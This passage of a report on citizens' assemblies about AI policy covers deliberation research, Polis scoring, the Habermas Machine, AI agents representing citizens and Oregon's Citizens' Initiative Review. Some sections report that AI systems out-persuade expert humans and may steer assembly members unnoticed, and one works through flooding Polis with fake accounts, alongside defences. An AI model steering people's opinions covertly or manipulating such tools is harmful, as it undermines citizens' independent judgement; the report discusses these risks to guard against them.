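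Now suppose all three have just heard the supplier say that the rate is about 2%, and they guess 1%, 2% and 3%. The group's average is 2% and its squared error is 64, almost the same as the members' average of 64.7. Diversity has hardly helped, because everyone made the same mistake. The equation holds in both cases, but the group is only more accurate than its average member if the members' errors differ, and a shared briefing can make them alike. This is the competence objection in mathematical form, and it explains why an assembly that looks like the whole country can still repeat a single witness's mistake.

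Landemore also relies on a model that Page published with the economist Lu Hong in 2004. In the model, people with different ways of tackling a problem take turns improving a solution. When one person gets stuck, another may see a way forward. Hong and Page proved that, under certain conditions, a randomly chosen group will outperform a group of the best individual problem-solvers, because the best ones tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places.

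The theorem's conditions are demanding. Members have to recognise a better solution when somebody suggests it, and critics say they lack this ability on technical questions. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem was mathematically trivial and did not support the social claims people had built on it. The philosopher Jason Brennan, a prominent sceptic about voters' competence, objected in the same year that nobody can work out from first principles how clever a real democracy is.

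In a student thesis responding to Brennan's scepticism, Schuttevaar concludes that mini-publics can make wise decisions, counting a decision as wise if relevant experts endorse it. Expert endorsement is a reasonable test of whether members have misunderstood the facts. It works less well where experts disagree, as they do about the risks of frontier models, and it would be odd to let experts overrule members on a question of values.

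For an assembly on AI, it is easier to defend the modest version of the diversity argument, which is that members can contribute information the engineers don't have. A claimant whose pay changes every week may know why the software flags an honest form as suspicious. That knowledge may help a statistician decide what to measure, though it doesn't give the claimant statistical expertise.

### The learning phase, step by step

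The learning phase has to give members enough information without letting any one person control it. Roberts (2020) argues in *Experts and evidence in deliberation* that more complex policy decisions need more expertise, and that this expertise needs democratic oversight. But organisers have little guidance on what role witnesses should play, how to find and select them, or what form their evidence should take.

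Learning usually starts with a briefing paper, which gives whoever writes it an advantage in the argument. Organisers of deliberative polls ask an advisory group of people with opposing interests to check the paper for balance. For the juries on explainability, three people with knowledge of the subject and no stake in the answer reviewed the scenarios, presentations, questionnaires and planned activities for bias. In the welfare case, a useful rule would require both the office and a claimants' organisation to approve the paper, and the paper to include both sides' versions of any figure they dispute.

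Organisers then choose the experts. In the British juries, some witnesses gave a neutral account and others openly argued for a position. A neutral witness can explain how a random forest works, but looking for the weak point in the supplier's case takes an opponent with a motive. An assembly that hears only neutral witnesses relies heavily on the organisers being right about their neutrality.

Members can protect themselves most through cross-examination. Rountree (2021) analysed recordings and transcripts of two panels of Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a small group of voters studies a ballot measure and writes a statement about it for the rest of the electorate. The members could not redo the experts' work, so they developed a shared standard of whether a claim could be verified.

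This standard would help members assess a supplier's boasts. Nobody can yet check a promise that "the software will save 50 million over five years", but an auditor could confirm that "in last year's trial, it flagged 4,950 honest claims". However, "95% accurate" might also pass the test, and it is the figure most likely to mislead. The standard could also lead members to dismiss warnings about future AI systems simply because nobody can verify a forecast. Members therefore need to ask what a figure leaves out as well as where it came from. Anyone can ask how many of the people flagged were honest, once somebody has shown them why it matters.

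Practical exercises can help members learn enough to judge technical questions. According to Manchester Metropolitan University, the nine members of the Greater Manchester People's Panel for AI were not chosen by lottery but joined at AI roadshows, which began in July 2022 and aimed to reach traditionally marginalised communities. They then had two days of training. On the first day, they covered bias, explainability, the law and how a model learns patterns from data. They also learned consequence scanning, a method of listing a product's possible effects on people, including unintended ones. On the second day, they practised the method, learned another for modelling harms and then held a mock panel. A welfare assembly could go further by having members judge closed, anonymised claims before showing them what the software had decided and what investigators later found. An hour of this would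 probably teach them more about false alarms than a lecture would.

Members will think of new questions once they have understood the first ones, so they also need the power to call witnesses. As the first section described, only about a third of the processes in the OECD's study gave members the right to ask for more information or speakers. Timing matters as much as the formal right, because a member who finds a gap in the evidence on the last afternoon has little time to fill it.

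The remaining safeguard is technical staff who work for the members and have no other interest in the outcome. In the welfare case, a statistician could rerun the supplier's test on a sample of past claims and report how many honest people it flagged. Members would still be trusting an expert, so this doesn't fully answer the competence objection. But anyone giving a misleading account would have to get it past someone who is able to check it, is paid to do so and answers to the members.

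### The Swiss assembly of November 2025

The Swiss assembly had four days for all its work. On the first day, members talked in small groups about their own use of AI and agreed on rules for discussion. Marcel Salathé, a professor at EPFL, then explained the history of AI, how it works, the resources it needs, open models and Swiss initiatives. Two members of the Swiss parliament, one from the Centre and one from the Greens, discussed regulation, data security and digital sovereignty. Members ended the day by drafting ideas for the preamble of their report.

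The second day began with the "power walk", an exercise on inequality within the group. Members then questioned experts, including Salathé again and Olga Baranova of CH++, a Swiss association concerned with technology policy. In the afternoon, they discussed and voted on what mattered most to them, which produced eight groups of issues. Two weeks later, on the third day, they reduced these to five and split into five groups to write objectives. On the last day, they drafted proposals, debated them together and settled some disagreements by vote, following changes to the text on a large screen.

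The EPFL AI Center gives the total as 20 proposals, but its list contains 19, because the fifth issue has only one proposal addressed to society. The French text, which is the only version the members approved, in the EPFL AI Center's original report, has the same gap. In shortened form, the proposals were:

| Issue | Proposals to society | Proposals to policymakers |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the state | Involve citizens and experts in guiding and assessing national AI strategy; strengthen research | Create a federal office for AI and new technologies; fund AI research permanently |
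| Access and healthy use | Support groups that inform the public and deal with dependency; hold local events that favour human contact | Set up pools of experts for training and prevention; spend more on social, cultural and sporting activities |
| Work | Adopt protective measures and adapt training; use part of the funds of umbrella organisations and unions for retraining | Tax providers whose AI causes lasting job losses; support career changes |
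| Traceability | Create a label for human-made work; let authors refuse to have AI use their work | Recognise and promote the label; strengthen copyright |
| Responsible practice | Teach people of all ages about data protection, scams and the dangers of AI | Pass legislation and create an independent audit body; create a task force against cybercrime |

Some of these proposals, such as creating a Swiss federal AI office, are specific enough for a citizen to check in five years whether the government has acted. Others would need much more work before anyone could apply them. The proposed tax on job losses, for example, has no rate and no method for deciding whether AI caused a redundancy. None of the proposals has a budget or a deadline, and the members did not specify what the audit body could do to a company that failed its checks.

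For the label, the members suggested proving human authorship with a tamper-proof digital signature, possibly using a blockchain. A signature can show who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that a human wrote the contents, because a person can sign text that a chatbot produced. An expert could have pointed this out quickly, but the published programme has no expert hearings on the second weekend, when the members chose their final issues and drafted the proposals. In the Danish consensus conferences, by contrast, members decided on their questions before they cross-examined the experts. A short technical review of the Swiss drafts on the last morning would also have helped.

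It is harder to judge whether members deferred to the organisers, who stood to gain from the proposed research funding. Salathé, who briefed the members, co-directs the centre that organised the assembly, according to the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*. His talk covered Swiss initiatives, and the funding proposal gives EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss language model that EPFL helped to develop, as examples. Members may have deferred to him, or they may have already trusted universities. Before the assembly, 57% of the people who answered the recruitment survey trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. A second assembly with different experts would be needed to determine which explanation is right.

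The members deliberated without using AI, a point they emphasised in their preamble. They wanted to limit AI's power to make decisions on its own, and summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master". Working without AI prevented software from influencing the wording or leaving a minority's view out of a summary. It also fitted their insistence on human relationships. However, the programme had no session in which members tested an AI system together, so their first-hand knowledge came mainly from their own use. That omission would be serious for an assembly reviewing a particular system, but it matters less for one discussing national priorities.

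### The People's Panel on AI, 2023

The People's Panel on AI, an earlier British panel, learned very differently. Connected by Data ran it in the autumn of 2023, bringing together people from across England for a week. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) describes how members questioned experts and talked about their own experience. They also went to events at the AI Fringe, a programme of public discussions around the British government's AI Safety Summit, and followed news from the summit.

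This put members in contact with people who were arguing about AI policy at the time, so they heard more than prepared lectures. But the organisers of other events decided much of what members heard. A conference panel is also a poor substitute for a witness, because its speakers come to address an audience, not to answer members' questions.

The panel presented its recommendations at the end of the week, and the first was for a global governing body for AI that would include citizens. This makes the panel's priority clear but leaves open what the body could order a company or a government to do, which is where such proposals usually fail. The panel was unlikely to settle that question in a week spent on the whole of AI policy. The juries on explainability produced something much easier to use in the same number of days because they had one question and three options. Whether a panel reaches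 specific answers seems to depend at least as much on its mandate as on its members' ability.

Neither the Swiss exit survey nor Davies's account of the British panel measures what members learned. In Switzerland, 39 of the 40 members completed the survey. On average, they rated the neutrality of EPFL's team 9.8 out of 11 and the final report 10.4, and said they had come to see AI more favourably. Davies invited feedback on the British panel through an anonymous survey. Satisfaction is useful to know, but members can be satisfied with a briefing that misled them, especially if a good speaker gave it.

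### What knowledge tests can and cannot detect

Better evidence of learning comes from deliberative polls, because their organisers survey participants before and after. In the first British one, about 300 people spent a weekend in Manchester in 1994 discussing crime. In *Considered Opinions*, Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002) compared participants' answers to factual questions and found that they knew more by the end. Setälä and colleagues (2010) ran an experiment in Finland on nuclear power and traced much of their participants' learning to the briefing materials and contact with experts. So lay people can learn facts about a complicated policy in a short time.

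But a test of this kind usually checks whether participants have absorbed what the organisers consider correct. If the briefing contained an error, a member who had studied it carefully would repeat the error, and the organisers would mark it right. The Finnish result therefore shows that members learn from the people who brief them, which is encouraging when those people are reliable but is also what worries critics.

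None of these studies tested whether members would notice a misleading expert. The juries on explainability took the accuracy figures as given, and Rountree studied how members judged claims, not how often they judged them correctly. A fairly cheap experiment could test this with the two-jury design from Manchester and Coventry. Both juries would hear the same witnesses on the fraud software, but one would be told only that it was "95% accurate", while the other would also be told that 84% of the people it flagged were honest. Researchers would count how many members of the less informed jury asked for the missing number, and compare the two verdicts. Before anyone used the results, the researchers would have to tell the members what had been left out. A further pair of juries, with a statistician working for the members, could show whether that safeguard is worth its cost.

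## How deliberation works online and with AI tools

After members have learned enough about a question, they have to discuss it with each other, and good discussion is hard to scale up. If every table of ten needs a facilitator, an assembly of 1,000 people needs 100, plus someone to combine the notes from every table. Software can do parts of this work by chairing a small group, sorting the opinions of a large one, or drafting a text for members to amend. These jobs are very different, so evidence that software does one well is hardly evidence that it does the others well.

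### Small-group video with an automated moderator

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab built a platform on which small groups talk by video with an automated moderator instead of a human chair. Organisers supply the participants, an agenda, and arguments for and against each proposal. Participants queue to speak, and each turn has a time limit. The moderator prompts anyone who has said little, responds to offensive language and moves the group through the agenda. The group finishes with questions for a panel of experts. As in other deliberative polls, the group does not write a joint text.

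The main reason to automate the chair is to involve more people. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, a study co-written by James Fishkin, the inventor of deliberative polling, starts from the problem of "rational ignorance", which is that one person's opinion has so little effect on policy that most people have no good reason to study an issue. The study adds that those who do speak up are often unrepresentative. An invitation to deliberate gives ordinary people a reason to study an issue, and an automated chair lets organisers invite more of them.

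The platform has hosted a deliberation on Canadian foreign policy as well as Meta's forums. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay collection by Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, includes an account by Alice Siu, the lab's associate director. She reports that participants changed their opinions and came to trust democratic processes more, but she wants safeguards against misinformation, exclusion and domination by loud voices. Ohren and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gelauff, Fishkin, Siu and others as evidence that automated facilitation can make discussions more equal between men and women than traditional in-person formats do.

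Much of this evidence comes from people who built or run the platform. It is also unclear how much of the change in opinion the automated moderator caused, because briefing papers and experts change people's minds with a human moderator too. To find out, researchers would have to assign groups at random to a human or an automated moderator and keep everything else the same.

An automated moderator can count the minutes each person has spoken, but it is worse at working out why somebody is silent. In an assembly on a welfare office's fraud-detection software, a claimant might stop talking because another member has just called claimants cheats, and a prompt to "share your view" would not help much. Ohren and colleagues think that human facilitators remain essential because AI lacks the sensitivity to recognise when confusion is productive or when a disagreement needs closer discussion.

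### Mapping opinions with Polis

Polis is open-source software that maps the opinions of large numbers of people. Participants write short statements, such as "A person should check every flagged claim before a payment stops", and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements. They can't reply to each other, so there are no threads to argue in. The software then groups people who vote alike. It uses only their votes, so a group may include people of different ages, incomes and parties. Organisers get a map of the groups, the statements that divide them and the statements that most groups accept.

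To find the second kind, Polis calculates a group-informed consensus score for each statement:

*score = the product, over all opinion groups, of (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)*

Suppose 400 people vote on the fraud software and fall into groups of 300 and 100.

| Statement | Agreements in the group of 300 | Agreements in the group of 100 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office may stop a payment as soon as the software flags a claim | 285 | 10 | 74% | 0.10 |
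| The office may use the software if a person checks every flag first | 195 | 60 | 64% | 0.39 |

The first statement scores 286/302 × 11/102, or about 0.10, and the second scores 196/302 × 61/102, or about 0.39. The first would win a referendum by a larger margin, but the smaller group overwhelmingly rejects it. Because the score multiplies the groups' rates of agreement instead of averaging them, high agreement in one group can't make up for low agreement in another.

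The added 1 and 2 stop a few early votes from counting too heavily. If only one person in a group has voted and they agreed, the group contributes 2/3 to the product instead of 1. A group with no votes contributes 1/2.

A group's size hardly affects the score, so a group of 100 people can block a statement as effectively as a group of 300. Scores also fall as the number of groups rises. A statement with 65% support in each group scores about 0.42 with two groups and 0.27 with three, so organisers should only compare statements within the same exercise. A high score also does not make a statement useful. For example, "The office should treat claimants fairly" would settle nothing, but it would probably score higher than both statements in the table.

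Polis also works with votes rather than reasons, so two people's votes look identical even if one rejects a statement as too strict and the other as too lenient. The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that tools like Polis and Remesh can process little of the detail in what people write. This makes Polis more useful for choosing what an assembly should discuss than for replacing the discussion.

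### Drafting common statements with the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine writes the common text itself. Google DeepMind researchers and their colleagues named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. The main test of it, by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, involved 5,734 people in the UK, usually in groups of five. Each question took about 15 minutes:

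1. Every member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that member wrote.
4. The software treats the predicted rankings as votes in an election and shows members the leading drafts.
5. Members rank the drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The machine then produces revised drafts, and members rank those.

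The voting rule in the fourth step has to work when some drafts are almost the same. Suppose three of five members like two nearly identical drafts and the other two prefer a third. If each member voted only for a favourite, the three votes might split two to one between the similar drafts, and the third draft would tie for first place. If the software compares drafts in pairs, each of the similar drafts beats the third by three votes to two.

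Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and making one person in each the mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals, so the result does not show that the machine outperforms an experienced facilitator. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but members still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate set of raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised opinions fairly or included the minority's view, two qualities that matter more for an assembly.

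The criticisms in the fifth step helped. Members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64–68% of the time. In a separate experiment, revisions that used the criticisms ranked higher than revisions that ignored them, so members weren't simply favoring the later draft.

Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, so a group that splits four to one scores 60 and a group that splits three to two scores 20. The average score rose by about eight points, roughly what would happen if one person in every fifth group moved from the smaller side to the larger. The score did not change in groups that only read each other's opinions. But opinions converged similarly when a human mediator wrote the preferred statement, so the benefit may come from having a mediator, whether human or AI.

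The test closest to an assembly took place in April and May 2023. The Sortition Foundation, which selects assembly members by lottery, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population on several traits. The participants used the machine for one hour a week over three weeks, on nine questions including prisons, asylum and Brexit. They heard no experts and did no fact-finding. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

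An organiser who asks a chatbot to "write a consensus statement" can't assume these results apply. Tessler and colleagues tried the task with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model, using prompts but no special training, and it appeared to do worse than their own model. Today's models may well do better, but someone would have to test them. An ordinary chatbot prompt also leaves out the simulated election, which contributed most to the statements' popularity, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*

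Critics doubt that this counts as deliberation. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that members exchange messages with the machine but cannot interact with each other directly. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that the designers misread Habermas. On Volpe's reading, Habermas did not think discussion should be organised to reach consensus, so a system built to maximise endorsement may undermine people's freedom to work out their own position.

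Tessler and colleagues answer that people can endorse a statement without giving up their own view, since it can describe a disagreement that everybody recognises. That is a fair reply when the statement sets out the disagreement precisely, but a weaker one when the easiest way to win endorsement is to be vague. Every member of the welfare assembly might endorse "The office should use software responsibly and with proper human oversight", but the minister would not know whether a person has to check each flag. Organisers could guard against this by asking members, after each draft, to name one thing the office would have to do differently if it adopted the text.

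### The Waves trial in Camden

Demos, a British think tank, has tried some of these ideas on a real council question through Waves, a €1 million project with several partners. The first trial was on adult social care in the London borough of Camden. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes how over 1,200 residents first said what would matter most to them if they or a loved one needed care. The organisers then chose 41 of these volunteers by lottery to reflect the borough's population.

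The 41 participants met online three times, using Zoom and the PSi platform. The organisers then put the group's ideas to the wider population, and planned to bring the participants back to consider the response and reach conclusions. This order has a clear advantage over a single mass consultation, because the public can comment on worked-out proposals and the group that wrote them has to consider those comments.

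Trained facilitators led some discussions, while members ran others themselves, with software prompting those who had not spoken. Across the sessions, 83–93% of participants agreed that they had opportunities to share their opinions in the self-run discussions. If all 41 answered, between three and seven people did not agree each time. A facilitator would want to know who they were, because the average can be high even if the same few people stay silent at every meeting. One participant noticed two others who "hardly said a word" and seemed nervous. Several found even 10 to 15 minutes without a facilitator too long.

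The rest of the account is the organiser's impressions. Demos reports that participants bonded, got better at running their own discussions, and found that starting with cameras on helped them relate to each other in the later audio-only rooms. These are sensible observations from somebody who listened in, and Demos says it started out sceptical. But it gives no matching figure for discussions with a facilitator, so the 83–93% can't show what members gained or lost without one, and Demos considers the question unsettled.

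### Slowing people down on purpose

The Digital Democracy Lab made its software deliberately inconvenient, unlike most AI tools. Ohren and colleagues ran four one-day workshops in autumn 2024 on how the EU could support workers as AI changes the labour market. The Brussels workshop had about 30 participants, mostly from policymaking bodies and civil society. The others had 12 adults in Madrid, 16 economics students in Kraków and 12 people from technology and design in Dublin. None of these groups was an assembly chosen by lottery.

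Participants talked face to face and consulted a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which drew on 30 sources that everyone could see. They could question it only as a group. Everyone had to agree on one prompt, which a facilitator typed in, and the answer appeared on a shared screen. This made them discuss what they wanted to know before they got an answer. In several sessions, they argued about the assumptions behind different wordings instead of going straight to solutions.

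The software also used a 30-question quiz to sort each participant into one of eight types, such as "technology skeptic" or "worker advocate", and adjusted how it framed its answers accordingly. Online services usually hide this kind of profiling, but here participants could see it, and many called the types polarising and oversimplified. Participants in Kraków also dismissed government sources, while those in Madrid were uneasy about the news media. An organiser choosing "neutral" sources for a multinational assembly could easily miss these differences.

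Ohren and colleagues conclude that the obstacles made participants more curious and critical. Their evidence is field notes and hour-long conversations with facilitators after the workshops. They ran no comparison workshops with an ordinary chatbot and did not measure what participants learned. The team that designed the obstacles also judged their effect. Some of the difficulties were unplanned bugs that only frustrated people. The collective prompt is still worth copying because it takes little effort and stops private chats with an AI from replacing the group's conversation.

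In DemocracyNext's *New Paper*, Chwalisz, McKinney and others make a more general argument for this kind of caution. They argue that assemblies strengthen members' "deliberative muscles", including reasoning, dialogue and collaboration, and that too much automation weakens them. A language model might write a better first draft than a tired group, but members who never draft anything may find it harder to defend the text when officials question them.

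### Minority views and biased summaries

Tools that summarise opinions can easily omit rare ones. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, favour AI-supported deliberation but warn that minority views are often underrepresented in both language models' training data and the summaries the models write. Suppose 500 people comment on the fraud software, and four of them explain that it flags foster carers because their household size keeps changing. A summary of the main themes would probably leave this out, even though it might be the most useful information in the comments.

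The Habermas Machine did better than this on its own test. In groups that disagreed, the minority averaged 29% of members. Its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, which were written after the minority had criticised the first. That is encouraging, but Tessler and colleagues measured only where a statement fell between agreeing and disagreeing with a proposal. The foster carers' point is not a position on that scale, so a statement could be perfectly balanced by this measure and still omit it.

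The model that predicts members' rankings can also be unfair. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that it may misread people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. Their simulated votes would then go to statements they don't want. Members also rank real statements, so organisers can compare those rankings with the predictions. If the predictions are much more accurate for graduates than for people writing in a second language, the organisers should not let the simulated election choose the drafts.

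Another remedy is to choose several statements instead of one. *Habermolt* (2026) cites theoretical work by Fish and colleagues on choosing a set of statements that represents opinions in proportion. If an assembly of 40 chose five statements, for example, eight members who share a view would have a claim to one of them. Four foster carers would still be too few, so someone must also read the original comments. Two people could read a random sample of 100 comments without seeing the software's summary, list the points they found, and compare the lists. A random sample can also miss rare points, so organisers should publish every comment in searchable form and let members restore anything the summary dropped.

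Bias can also enter before contributions are summarised. Ohren and colleagues cite Alnemr's warning that software that enforces norms such as correct grammar can exclude storytelling and non-standard language. For example, a tool that rewrites a claimant's angry account of losing a payment as two tidy sentences about processing delays removes part of the evidence. Members should see the original beside any edited version.

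### When AI briefs the members

A chatbot that answers members' questions could make technical material much easier to follow, but it could also change their minds in ways nobody has chosen or noticed. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Unlike a canvasser's audience, assembly members also hear opposing arguments and have time to reflect, but an organiser can no longer assume that a human witness will be able to undo the effect of a slanted AI briefing.

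Ohren and colleagues cite research from their own project in which citizens often trusted AI too much, especially when it used authoritative, expert-sounding language. A briefing tool that members find clear and impartial may therefore be riskier than one they find irritating.

The opinion changes in the Habermas Machine's virtual assembly illustrate how hard it is to separate persuasion from deliberation. Support for easier asylum rules rose by 12 points among people who had heard no experts. Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups moved towards a position when the machine's statements favoured it, and found no significant relationship. However, the estimate was in the direction of such movement, and a study of this size could miss a modest effect, so the result doesn't establish whether the machine steered people.

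An assembly can reduce the risk by treating an AI briefing like witness testimony. Organisers would publish the instructions given to the model, its sources and a complete record of its answers. Members would question the model together, as in the Digital Democracy Lab, and opposing witnesses would hear the answers and respond. Organisers could also measure the briefing's effect by giving it to half the tables, giving the others a printed paper approved by both sides, and surveying everyone before the tables mix. If members who received the AI briefing had moved much further towards one option, the whole assembly should know before it votes.

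### Fake participants

An open online consultation is much easier to flood with accounts run by one person or by software than an assembly that seats people by lottery and can check their identity. Enríquez and colleagues say that no individual or group, including bots, should dominate a discussion, but Polis's scoring is particularly vulnerable because a group's size hardly affects the score.

In the earlier example, the statement that the office may use the software if a person checks every flag scored 0.39. Suppose somebody adds 30 fake accounts that all vote against it, and the grouping software puts them in a third group. Overall support would fall only from 64% to 59%, but the new group would multiply the score by 1/32, reducing it to about 0.01. If the accounts voted for every other statement, those scores would barely change, and this statement would fall to the bottom of the list.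 The attack works only if the grouping software treats the accounts as a separate group. That is not certain, but a person running all 30 accounts can make it more likely by having them vote alike.

The simplest defence against fake accounts is to mail a single-use code to each randomly chosen address and accept votes only from people who have one. Organisers who want to keep a consultation open to everybody can report the votes of verified people separately. They can also use the open stage only to collect ideas, so that fake accounts can add bad suggestions but can't remove good ones. The assembly would then decide which ideas to pursue.

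### Tools made by the companies under review

Google DeepMind developed the Habermas Machine, and the Digital Democracy Lab used an OpenAI model. This matters little if an assembly is discussing social care, but if it is judging one of those companies' models, that company's software should not summarise the evidence or draft the verdict. Even if the company behaved impeccably, a member's complaint about it might be missing from the summary. Critics could reasonably ask why, and organisers would struggle to prove that the omission was innocent.

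Ohren and colleagues also worry that the public has no oversight of how these tools change. A supplier could update a model between an assembly's second and third weekends, and the same comments might then produce a different summary. Organisers can reduce their dependence on suppliers by using open-source software such as Polis, or by running a language model on their own computers and keeping the same version for the whole assembly. They could also give the same comments to models from two rival companies and have members examine the differences. This is a useful but incomplete check, since both companies may have an interest in light regulation.

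Enríquez and colleagues would keep language models away from formal democratic decisions and use them to help people find information, express themselves and understand others. By that standard, an assembly on AI should write its own recommendations but could use a model for translation or sorting comments, as long as people can check the results.

### Sending an AI agent instead of a person

All the tools so far require people to take part themselves. *Habermolt* points out that AI can speed up mediation, but participants still have to read, write and come back. One proposed solution is for each person to brief an AI agent, which then deliberates with other people's agents.

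In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, the largest test of this idea covered here, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind asked 746 Americans to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities, using three processes in random order. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then took part in the discussion on their behalf. In the last, a single AI interviewed the participant and wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction out of 10 was 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI.

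Anthis and colleagues say that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation. That figure matches the questionnaire participants filled in after each process. The share is about 53% when calculated from the rounded averages on the 10-point scale, and 40% when calculated from the reported effects on ratings collected during the discussions. Agents did better on fairness, which participants rated almost as highly with agents as with direct participation.

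The bigger limitation is that even "direct" participation didn't involve talking to another person, so the results can't show how agents compare with a citizens' assembly. When asked to imagine discussing the issue with other people, participants split evenly over whether they would prefer that or an agent.

A separate experiment showed how agents can distort a decision. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions between agents representing invented people and scored how close the final budget came to what each person wanted. The score is 100 minus half the sum of the differences between the wanted and final amounts for each priority. For example, someone who wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 across four priorities but got 25 for each would score 80, since the differences add up to 40.

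People got closer to their preferred budget if they told their agent to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents had more influence if they spoke later or were built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and less if they were built on Mistral Large. If the welfare assembly used agents, a member's influence could therefore depend on which model they got and whether they knew how to instruct it. Equal limits on length, random speaking order and the same model for everyone would help make influence more equal, though a single shared model would give every agent the same blind spots.

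The agents also agreed too easily. In 1,000 discussions where Anthis and colleagues had them write policies in ordinary language, every group agreed at the earliest possible round. Agreement this quick about AI would worry the organisers of a real assembly. The researchers switched to budgets because dividing a fixed sum makes disagreement harder to avoid.

Supporters have two good arguments for using AI agents to represent people. People could contribute to many more decisions than they have time for, and agents could examine information that companies or governments won't show to the public. The second benefit creates a problem for oversight, because if an agent accepts a company's safety case after reading confidential documents, the person it represents can't see why or judge whether they would have accepted it too.

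Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels, in the collection by Barry and colleagues, object more fundamentally to simulating citizens. They argue that systems that take people's data without consent to imitate their political input undermine empowerment and the building of civic skills, and that good policies can't make up for the absence of real people. Their point about consent applies most strongly to simulated citizens generated from survey data, and less to the agents in the experiment, whose owners had agreed to take part and gave them instructions.

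Even when a person consents to being represented by an agent, the agent starts from their views before the discussion, and an assembly is partly meant to find out what people think once they have discussed the issue. Participants' own budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 when an agent took part for them. The difference is small, but both discussions consisted almost entirely of AI agents, and in neither did participants meet in person with someone who had lost a payment by mistake.

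Simulated citizens would be safer as a way to test draft briefings. Organisers could show a draft to a hundred of them to find confusing passages or missing questions, then discard the simulated opinions. Agents could also help people outside the assembly comment on its drafts, provided those people can read and correct what the agent submits. Agents would have no seat or vote in either role.

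## How an assembly could review a policy recommendation

Most of the assemblies described so far started from a question and wrote their own proposals, whereas a reviewing panel starts from a proposal somebody else has written. Its members have to work out what the proposal would do, who would gain and lose, and whether the reasons for it are sound.

Reviewing a policy recommendation is a smaller job than drafting one. The Swiss assembly had four days to cover all of AI policy, and it produced proposals without budgets or deadlines. A panel reviewing one finished text can spend the same four days examining its weak points and questioning its author.

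The drawback is that the recommendation's author has already decided what is up for discussion. *Of the People, By the Algorithm* (Rymon, 2025), a review of research on AI and democratic representation, gives a French example of how much this matters. During the Yellow Vests crisis of 2019, the government and the protesters ran rival online consultations on the same software. The government's consultation covered four themes, used a restrictive questionnaire, and didn't allow debate. The protesters' consultation covered eight themes, let people debate and vote, and showed which proposals were popular.

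A panel that may only accept or reject a proposal is much like someone filling in the government's questionnaire, so its mandate should let it ask for alternatives. The panel should also ask what a decision-maker needs to know about the proposal.

### Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review

The best-tested model is Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, which the state legislature created in 2009 and made a regular institution in 2011. Citizens in Oregon can put a proposed law to a statewide vote by collecting enough signatures. *Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections* (Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues) points out that voters often lack essential information about these measures. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review* (Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues) describes the link between a small deliberating panel and the whole electorate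 it writes for as the review's distinguishing feature.

The rules are in the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 250 — Initiative and Referendum*:

1. A commission chooses one or more measures to review. Eight of its 11 members are former panelists or moderators. They consider what a measure would cost, whether it would amend the state constitution, and whether they can afford a review.
2. The commission selects 18 to 24 voters from a representative sample, matching the electorate as far as practicable on place of residence, party, voting history and age.
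3. The panel meets for three to five consecutive days. The measure's sponsors name two people to argue for it, and the commission names two to argue against it. Both sides get equal time unless a majority of panelists decides otherwise.
4. Panelists write statements of up to 250 words each. One summarises their key findings, and others give the arguments for and against. They can add how many of them agreed with the findings.
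5. The advocates read the drafts and comment on them, and the panel decides whether to change anything.
6. The state prints the statements in its official voters' pamphlet, with a notice that they are not the state's opinion.

The procedure separates findings from arguments, so a voter who disagrees with the panel's majority can still use the findings. The voter can also read the best case for their own side, written by people who heard both sides.

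### What the statements did for voters

*Empowering Voters through Better Information* (Gastil, Knobloch and Richards, 2015) evaluated nine panels held between 2010 and 2014. Three of the five panels in 2014 were pilots outside Oregon's statewide system. Before each 2014 vote, the researchers surveyed people on their knowledge of the measure and compared those who had read the panel's statement with a control group.

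| Measure in 2014 | Panel's vote | Election result | Correct answers, control group | Correct answers, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon, open primaries | 14–5 against | 68% against | 36% | 44% |
| Oregon, labels on genetically modified food | 11–9 against | 51% against | 39% | 56% |
| Colorado, labels on genetically modified food | 11–9 for | 66% against | 36% | 50% |
| Jackson County, genetically modified seeds | none taken | 66% for | 50% | 65% |
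| Phoenix, pensions | none taken | 57% against | 34% | 44% |

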